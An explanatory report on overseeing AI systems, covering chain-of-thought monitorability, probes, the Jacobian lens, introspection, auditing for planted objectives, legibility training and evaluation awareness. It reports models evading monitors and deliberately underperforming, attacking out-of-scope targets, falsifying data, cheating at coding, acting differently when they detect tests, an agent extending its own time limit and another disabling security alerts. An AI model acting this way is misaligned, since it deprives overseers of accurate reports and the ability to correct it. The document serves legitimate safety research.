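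When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, overseers have no written reasoning to read. OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks this way than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning, measured by how long they take people, may have grown about tenfold.

Astra can also change the form of its reasoning when instructed. OpenAI tests this with harmless instructions, such as using only lowercase letters in the chain of thought. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded, including when it deliberately underperformed on a test. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a task inside unrelated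 text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought. This is only partly reassuring, because the set of such tasks is growing.

OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. When the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. But some of the improvement could reflect misbehaviour that had become harder for the monitor to detect.

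Even legible reasoning can be hard to interpret. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK institute found that Astra often considered whether a target was within its permitted scope and then attacked a target outside it. Astra also frequently considered that the exercise might be a simulation. Although the institute could read this reasoning, it did not know how much the thought of a simulation had influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly recognised the simulation, the attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real systems.

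OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has more control over its chain of thought. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward particular chains of thought to any significant degree, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a separate concern among outsiders about looped Transformers, an architecture in which a signal passes through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. The experts it quotes mostly feared the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until no readable steps remained. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

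*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year monitoring will very probably no longer be adequate for the ways developers now use it. OpenAI is less definite, but says that a few more declines like this one would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

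### Linear probes

Activations could provide evidence that a model does not write down. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe. At any one layer and position in the text, a model's activation is a list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is the list of weights. To build a probe for truth, researchers collect activations from statements they know to be true or false, then choose w and b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. If h were (2, 1), with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the total would be 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability p would be 82%. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

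A probe detects only the concept its builders chose, and training it requires labelled examples. People can label only the cases in which they know the truth, which is also a problem in eliciting latent knowledge. Probes had early success with models trained to answer wrongly, but one failed to detect misleading answers that models had learned to give from human feedback.

A successful probe may also find something the model never uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) notes that probes show a correlation between activations and a concept, which does not establish that the concept affects the output. Establishing that requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes.

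### Translating activations into words

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs no labels, and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. It estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

A model's layers update the activation at each position in turn, and the model chooses its next token from the final layer. A small change at an earlier layer therefore shifts the final activations at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of how much each final number moves for a small change in each earlier number. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix for each layer ℓ:

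J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ at or after t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ translates it approximately into the terms of the final layer. The model's own output step, W_U, then gives every token a score:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The "norm" step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts picks out concepts the model is generally ready to mention, rather than what it is about to say in one text.

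The model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In its middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this concept, the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activation with "ant" and left the rest unchanged, and the answer changed to "6".

Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the concept took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answer, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "ant" pattern already contains some "6". If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

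The concepts the lens can name account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, yet this kind of reasoning seems to depend mostly on them. The researchers built probes for the unspoken concept in 90 questions and split each probe into a part the lens can express and a remainder. Swapping the lens part, which was only 10–15% of the probe, changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed, so most of what these probes picked up had little effect of its own on the answer.

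### Where the lens misleads or sees nothing

Other tasks don't use these concepts. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping in "French" made the model name the wrong language, and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So a word that appears in the lens may play no part in the task.

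Information can also guide the model without appearing in the lens. When the model was asked to continue a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When it was asked how long a line was, it gave the right number, and numbers then appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model that had practised some misbehaviour until it was automatic might carry it out without any trace in the lens. They regard the lens as a useful addition to monitoring but do not claim it is sufficient.

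The basic lens can also show only what a single token can express, so "prompt injection" (an instruction hidden in text that a model reads) appears as two separate words. A concept that people have no word for might not appear in any recognisable form. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, including most of those from roughly the first third of the layers.

The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. In one test, "fake" appeared while Opus 4.5 was reading search results that an auditor had fabricated. In another, it appeared when Opus 4.6 decided to invent a software fault after failing to find a real one. In a third, it appeared while Sonnet 4.5 was reading emails in a staged scenario. The word accompanied suspicion of a source in the first case, a plan to deceive in the second and recognition of a test in the third. The researchers could tell these apart because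 they had the whole transcript and knew how each test worked. An automatic alarm triggered by the word "fake" would flag all three cases, though only the second involved a plan to deceive.

People with internal access can also change a model's internal states, as the staged scenario shows. Sonnet 4.5 learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which gave it material for blackmail. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the activation patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still declined in the other 167, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour. But an overseer who had watched only the original runs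 would have put the risk at close to zero.

### Whether models can report their own states

A more direct method is to ask the model. Its answer is useful only if the model has some access to the states it describes, and it could instead imitate the human descriptions of inner life in its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a language model because developers trained it to say so fails the second criterion. Third, the influence must be internal, which rules out a model that infers its state from its own earlier output. Fourth, the model must represent that it is in the state before reporting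 it. Stimulating a model to say "love" would produce the sentence "I am thinking about love" even if the model had not represented that state before the word came out.

Lindsey planted states in a model and asked about them to distinguish introspection from plausible guessing. He recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by some word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for that word's concept. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. A model that was only guessing would claim to notice an injection about as often in trials without one as in trials with one. It could also name the injected concept only by luck, since nothing in the conversation mentioned it.

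Claude Opus 4.1, which did best along with Opus 4, noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before using the word. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the patterns while the model answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found that they did not make it say "yes" more often.

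He acknowledges that the results for his fourth criterion are indirect. Success also depended heavily on the set-up. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. In one failure, after he injected "ocean", the model produced a denial that it had detected any thought, followed by a remark that the ocean remained calm.

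When a model reports injections this rarely, a "yes" is much stronger evidence than a "no". Suppose that half of 100 trials contain an injection and that the model reports one in five of them and never raises a false alarm. It says "yes" 10 times and is always right. It says "no" 90 times, but 40 of those trials contain an injection, so a "no" lowers an overseer's estimate of the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

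*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public and found that the ability comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma3-27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished model made no false reports. At a mild injection strength, however, it detected only 10.8% of injections and also named the concept in only 4.6%. In another model, training on good examples alone did not produce the ability, which first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

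Part of the ability seems to be suppressed. When the researchers removed an activation pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose to 63.8% and its rate of correct naming to 24.1%. Apparently, training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having internal states. False alarms rose too, to 7.3%, which would be a serious problem if the state were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 contained it, the model would report about 64 of them and raise about 723 false alarms, so only about 8% of its reports would be right. A small trained adjustment to the model did better, raising detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms.

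These experiments test models on patterns that someone has just inserted, but an overseer wants to know about goals and reasons that arose in ordinary training. Good performance on the first might not carry over to the second. Lindsey mentions that models sometimes wrongly describe how they do calculations, a process they learned in training.

Work with the Jacobian lens suggests another limit on what models can report. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activity pattern for a different item into the part the lens can express and the rest, then swapped in each part separately. The lens part, about 6–7% of the pattern, brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest. If reports draw mainly on this small portion of a model's activity, even an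 honest model could leave out much of what guides its behaviour, because it is not in a form the model can report.

A model that could introspect well could still be dishonest about what it found. Lindsey speculates that the same ability might support more advanced deception. Self-reports are therefore most useful when an overseer can compare them with evidence the model did not supply.

### Searching for a planted objective

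Auditing experiments combine these methods. Researchers plant a hidden objective in a model and have others look for it, so they can score the search against a known answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the reward models used in its training had fixed biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide this from users. Marks and colleagues then tested whether teams with different levels of access could discover the objective.

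An auditor with black-box access can only send text to a model and read what comes back. White-box access adds the model's activations. *AuditBench* (2026) comprises 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and an AI agent investigates them with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded most often with black-box tools that used a second model to generate many varied prompts. It succeeded less often with white-box tools that read or altered activations, even though they gave it more access to the model.

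One likely reason is that the right prompt will elicit a planted behaviour, so a wide search for prompts works well. White-box tools might do better against an objective that almost never affects the output. The investigator was also an AI agent, and human teams might use the same tools better or worse. Still, the result suggests that raw access helps an auditor little without a tool that turns it into usable evidence.

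One candidate is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues applied to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained with a planted objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 entries at the start of the model's answers, even for neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective, and an older lens found neither word in either place it was needed. However, the researchers knew the objective and were looking for those two words. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant", and then work out what they meant.

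A second planted case raises the question of false alarms. Developers trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, then rewarded it in coding exercises, where it learned to cheat. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "trick" and "secretly" as the model began to answer. These words were already common after training on the documents alone, before any reward for cheating. The lens cannot distinguish whether they were an early warning that the model would learn to cheat or only an effect of its recent training on text about cheating.

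Outside auditors seldom get to use such tools. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that they generally have only black-box access to models before release. Apollo Research had slightly more access when it tested Astra for OpenAI, with three days in all and a readable chain of thought for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, at the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of Astra's samples across Apollo's tests included a statement in the chain of thought that it was being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it could not check how often that model had recognised a test.

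## Reasoning that people can see but not follow

Even if better tools let an overseer read every step of a system's reasoning and know that nothing was missing, she might be unable to follow it. The reasoning could be too long, use concepts she does not have, or contain steps that no human mind can perform.

### Length, unfamiliar concepts and impossible steps

Two remedies for length are more time and decomposition, which means dividing the reasoning into parts that different people can check. Both have limits. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for every token it writes. A person could do any one of these on paper, but doing them all at one a second would take over 6,000 years. A million people sharing the work could finish in about two days, but none of them would know why the model had produced that word. *We Can't Understand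 AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) makes a similar point about biology. Scientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, but the map alone does not explain how the worm works. People can confirm every step without seeing how the parts fit together, as with the proof split into a hundred thousand sub-cases.

When people can't follow reasoning because it uses an unfamiliar concept, teaching them the concept can help. A beginner cannot follow a chess commentary that keeps mentioning "pins" (attacks on a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one), but she can learn the idea in minutes. Hewitt and colleagues add that the concept must be one the learner can grasp with help, even if she could not have found it alone.

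Steps that no human mind can perform are harder to define, because a person with enough paper could imitate any single operation of a computer. But she may be unable to weigh thousands of details together and see the result as one judgement. People have abilities like this too. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) points out that people easily recognise a face but struggle to explain in words why it belongs to a particular person. A longer or more finely divided explanation would not let a stranger recognise that face. The stranger could still test the ability by showing photographs of people whose names she knows. An overseer likewise has to judge such a step by its results.

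### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that AlphaZero's network nevertheless contains many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether the network also contains concepts that people lack but could learn.

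They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers one line of play to others. The researchers recorded the network's activations along the preferred line (z⁺) and along weaker lines (z⁻). They then looked for a list of numbers v, the concept vector, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

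at every move of the lines they compared. Such a vector picks out something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Of all the vectors that fit, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero and removes irrelevant detail. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labels, so nobody has to know in advance what the concept is.

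To find the vectors that represented teachable concepts, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They then compared it with a student trained on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

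To test for novelty, the researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and tried to reconstruct each concept vector from the activations that each set produced. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both tests. "Novel" here means closer to AlphaZero's games than to human ones, so some players may already know the idea.

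Four of the world's best grandmasters then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where it would tempt the opponent to push a pawn, then moved it back to the square the grandmaster chose. Pushing the pawn exposes the opponent's king, and in one line this lets AlphaZero give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards. Other lessons failed. One player found AlphaZero's move in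 a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a related puzzle afterwards, and players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

The percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for three players and 16 for the fourth, or 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lessons and 24 out of 52 after them. If both sets of puzzles were equally hard and the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 25. But the second set may have been easier, and because all four players had lessons, nobody knows how much they would have improved without them. They may also have learned AlphaZero's general style, such as giving up pieces for space, but not the particular concepts. A lesson on random AlphaZero positions, like the one the student networks had, would have helped to separate these explanations.

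The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), concludes that machines can guide discovery and teaching at the highest human level. The results make it plausible that exceptional experts can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but they do not show what share, because the researchers had already discarded almost all the ideas that another network could not learn quickly. Schut and colleagues also distinguish such ideas from AlphaZero's computing power, which nobody can teach. Even after the lessons, the players chose AlphaZero's move less than half the time. An overseer with their skill who vetoed every move she would not have played would therefore have vetoed most of AlphaZero's moves in these positions.

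### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles because people and AlphaZero share no language for its concepts. Hewitt and colleagues propose to create one by coining new words, or neologisms. Some would name machine concepts that people need to learn, and others would name human concepts that developers want a model to follow. People could combine these words with others instead of repeating a long description each time. An unfamiliar word would also remind researchers that a machine concept may not match a human one. Assuming that it does is a common mistake, which researchers may make if, for example, they find a pattern in a network that roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative and call it "sentiment".

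A model represents each word it reads as a list of numbers. Developers can add a new word and adjust only that word's numbers until requests containing it have the intended effect. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controls the length of answers, another that makes answers more varied, and a third that means a good answer by the model's own standards.

Critics could reply that existing words are enough, since a long description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think it would be too cumbersome. They also acknowledge the more serious difficulty that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. An overseer who can ask a model for more or less of some quality can control that quality without learning what it is.

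*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tried to close this gap by asking models to explain the new words in ordinary language. One word was trained to produce incorrect answers, and the model correctly explained that it did. But people already understood the concept of an incorrect answer. A harder test would use a concept unfamiliar to people, like AlphaZero's, and check whether they could predict the model's behavior after reading its explanation.

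### Training a system to be legible

Developers can also train a system to write reasoning that people can follow. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to reach correct final answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

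The researchers then set up a game between two models. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, estimates whether each one is correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when it plays a "helpful" role, and of wrong solutions when it plays a "sneaky" one. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest deceptive solutions, so the old tricks stop working.

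In the version that worked best, the reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch of solutions to the same problem. If a solution scores above average, its reward is V′ if it fits the prover's role and −V′ if it does not. The reward for any other solution is −1. For example, if three solutions score 3, 1 and −1, the average is 1 and only the first is above it. In the helpful role, the reward for the first solution is 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong, and the reward for each of the other two is −1.

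In one problem from the study, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution gave 9 × 5 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and got 75 for the father's age. A reader who checks only the arithmetic would catch the first error but not the second.

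After this training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model. But the prover's accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

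The method also seems to need a verifier of the right size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all. If so, this training might not help when the capability gap is very large. It also requires problems with known answers, and the study tested it only on easy problems.

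Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss of accuracy that comes with making solutions checkable by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer and a translator to rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier could check. The solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained with the older method scored 22.3%. Some of that difference may be because the single model had no room to reason before writing its solution. The experiment showed that dividing the work can preserve accuracy, but it used small, old models and didn't test whether people could follow the translated solutions.

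### Whether oversight forfeits the advantage

The legibility tax might seem to support a more general argument that people cannot oversee a highly capable system and also benefit from its superior ability:

1. The system's advantage over people comes from reasoning that people cannot follow.
2. To oversee the system, people must confine it to reasoning they can follow.
3. Overseeing the system therefore forfeits its advantage.

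The claim that a system's advantage comes from reasoning people cannot follow is at most partly true, since a system can also gain an advantage by performing many ordinary steps that people can follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) provides some evidence for the claim. Researchers trained models on different kinds of written reasoning. Long reasoning texts from the model R1 improved accuracy most, and people rated them the hardest to understand. Simple, correct steps generated by an algorithm were the easiest to understand and helped least. But readers mainly found R1's texts demanding and frustrating, and some might have been able to follow them with more time. The study also tested which texts make good training material, and a model may reason differently from the texts it learned from.

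The claim that people must confine the system's reasoning is weaker still, because people may be able to follow the justification for a result that was found by unfamiliar means. People can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8051 without knowing how a computer found the factors, and a machine-checked proof can be reliable however strange the search that produced it. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can check whether it is correct, whatever reasoning the model used to find it. They suggested separating the task of finding a solution from the task of making it legible, as Kim and Lee later did, and thought that their own measurements might exaggerate the tax for this reason.

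This reply works only if there is a justification that people can follow. A player who announces checkmate in three moves can demonstrate it against every defence. But many of the AlphaZero analyses that the grandmasters studied end with "White is slightly better", which no short argument can prove. Much advice about business, medicine or policy can't be proved that way either. In these cases, overseers have to rely on track records, accept only proposals they can check, or give up some of the AI's advantage.

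A justification also covers only the claim it supports. Suppose a system proves that its plan for a power grid will prevent blackouts. The proof may be sound, but the system could have chosen this plan over others that would also work because this one makes the grid depend on the system. An overseer who wants to know why the system chose the plan needs evidence about its original reasoning. A translator trained only to preserve the answer does not provide that evidence. Rost notes that when decisions bind citizens, some theories of legitimacy also require reasons that those citizens can understand.

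The argument is therefore too broad. Oversight takes little effort when a result can be checked separately from the reasoning behind it, but it may take a great deal when the overseer has to trust the system's judgement or motives.

### Meaning that readers supply

Training for legibility assumes that people can tell when they have followed something. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave reasons to doubt this in a study at Xerox, described in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) and a 1987 book of the same title. She observed people using a large photocopier for the first time with instructions from a computer, which the later edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, calls an "expert help system".

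Suchman analysed these encounters as if they were conversations and found that the machine was insensitive to users' particular circumstances. It followed its designers' plan of what users would do and detected little of what they actually did. Users can easily read too much into instructions from such a machine. If it repeats an instruction because it has detected no change, for example, a user may think it has noticed her mistake.

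Suchman connected this with work by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had found that people could make sense of arbitrary answers to their questions. She thought his finding helped explain the success of DOCTOR, an early program that imitated a therapist. Users treated its replies as signs of an underlying intention, and much of its apparent intelligence came from their own interpretation.

Her findings suggest that a text can seem coherent because the reader has made it so. They do not show that the reasoning texts of modern language models are empty, since these models respond to far more of what a person says. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* tested something similar by asking people which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later ones, then comparing their answers with the measured effects of altering steps. People were right 29% of the time, when guessing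 would have given 25%. Even when people largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time, so agreement among readers was weak evidence that they had understood the text.

### Whether explanations reduce unwarranted reliance

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance, although developers often add them in the hope that people will notice when an answer is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect output or delegating decisions to a system when this is inappropriate.

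Explanations can even make the problem worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled, preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including incorrect ones.

Explanations that lead people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, can look like an improvement. Suppose that 80 of a system's 100 answers are right. Without explanations, a user accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 90% and 60%. She now judges 80 answers correctly instead of 68, because most of the answers are right. But she also accepts 12 wrong answers instead of 8, so she catches fewer of the system's errors.

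In the experiment, explanations that contained inconsistencies could reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. A reader can detect a contradiction without knowing the right answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that people notice whether a model's responses are consistent more readily than whether they are correct. A wrong answer with a consistent explanation may therefore be especially hard to catch.

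## Who can act on, stop or change the other

Someone who finds a fault in an AI system's work still has to act on it. Over months, people hold nearly all the power because they build, run and can delete AI systems. During a single task, however, a system may do damage before anyone reacts.

### What people can do to a model

Developers choose what a model learns from and which behaviour its training rewards, so they can change its habits more directly than any employer can change an employee's. Overseers also decide what a model sees. They can keep passwords out of its files, or send it a hundred versions of the same request to learn which detail changes the answer.

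Copying and resetting make such experiments more precise. A person remembers a question they have already answered, but testers can restore a model from a saved copy and start afresh as often as they like. This lets them search for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, a test of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of showing at least one case. Developers who keep copies from several stages of training can also see when a behaviour first appeared.

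Some outside assessors now share part of this access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as offering them saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. He argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

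A model cannot return its overseer to an earlier state and try again. Training on human ratings comes fairly close, though, because it tests many answers on many raters.

People can also switch a system off, most easily when the model runs only on its developer's own computers. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and an organisation that depends on a system may find it very hard to stop using it.

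### What AI systems can do during a task

An AI agent works faster than a person, and many copies can work at once. It also acts directly on files, accounts and programs, so it can carry out a step as soon as it chooses one.

Ordinary software can cause great harm through speed alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The program hid nothing and could not resist a shutdown. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses this case to dispute the idea that a system must be very good at hiding to cause severe harm.

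Limits that people set in advance do not depend on how fast anyone reacts. Knight's program sent about 1,500 orders a second on average, so a separate program that cut the connection after 10,000 orders would have stopped it in about seven seconds. But someone has to think of the right limit beforehand, and the system must be unable to change it.

An AI agent with access to tools can sometimes weaken human control over it, even by misreading an instruction. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a 2024 test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In a case at OpenAI, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack,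 a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts.

Passi and Singh, who studied agents in a computational biology laboratory, argue that a pause button is useless to a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They are replying to companies, which often answer worries about agents by pointing out that the user can interrupt them at any time. An agent that asked permission for every action would give the user more chances to intervene, but would remove most of the benefit of delegating the work. Passi and Singh recommend adding pauses only at selected points and setting an agent's permissions before it starts.

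### When a model recognises a test

Testing before release is one of the overseer's greatest advantages. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use test results to decide whether to release a model and how closely to monitor it. But test results are good evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use only if it behaves the same way during tests.

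Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of their runs. If its successor behaves the same way in real use but recognises 98% of tests, they will see it in 0.2%. The new model will look ten times safer when it is no safer in real use. Testers can copy and reset a model to run more tests, but they would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

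Models often recognise tests, and newer ones generally do so more. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which models judged whether records came from tests or real use. On records of agents at work, the best model scored 0.95 and people scored 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

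Exact rates are less reliable than this trend. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that the ranking of models can change depending on which model produced the examples of real use. The wording of a question that reveals one model's ability to recognise tests can also make another model appear to be guessing. Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes on activations could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

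A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

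The models' success seemed to depend most on what they thought the test was for. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in text, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. These groups could have differed in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and all six models came from one company.

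Other models may respond differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

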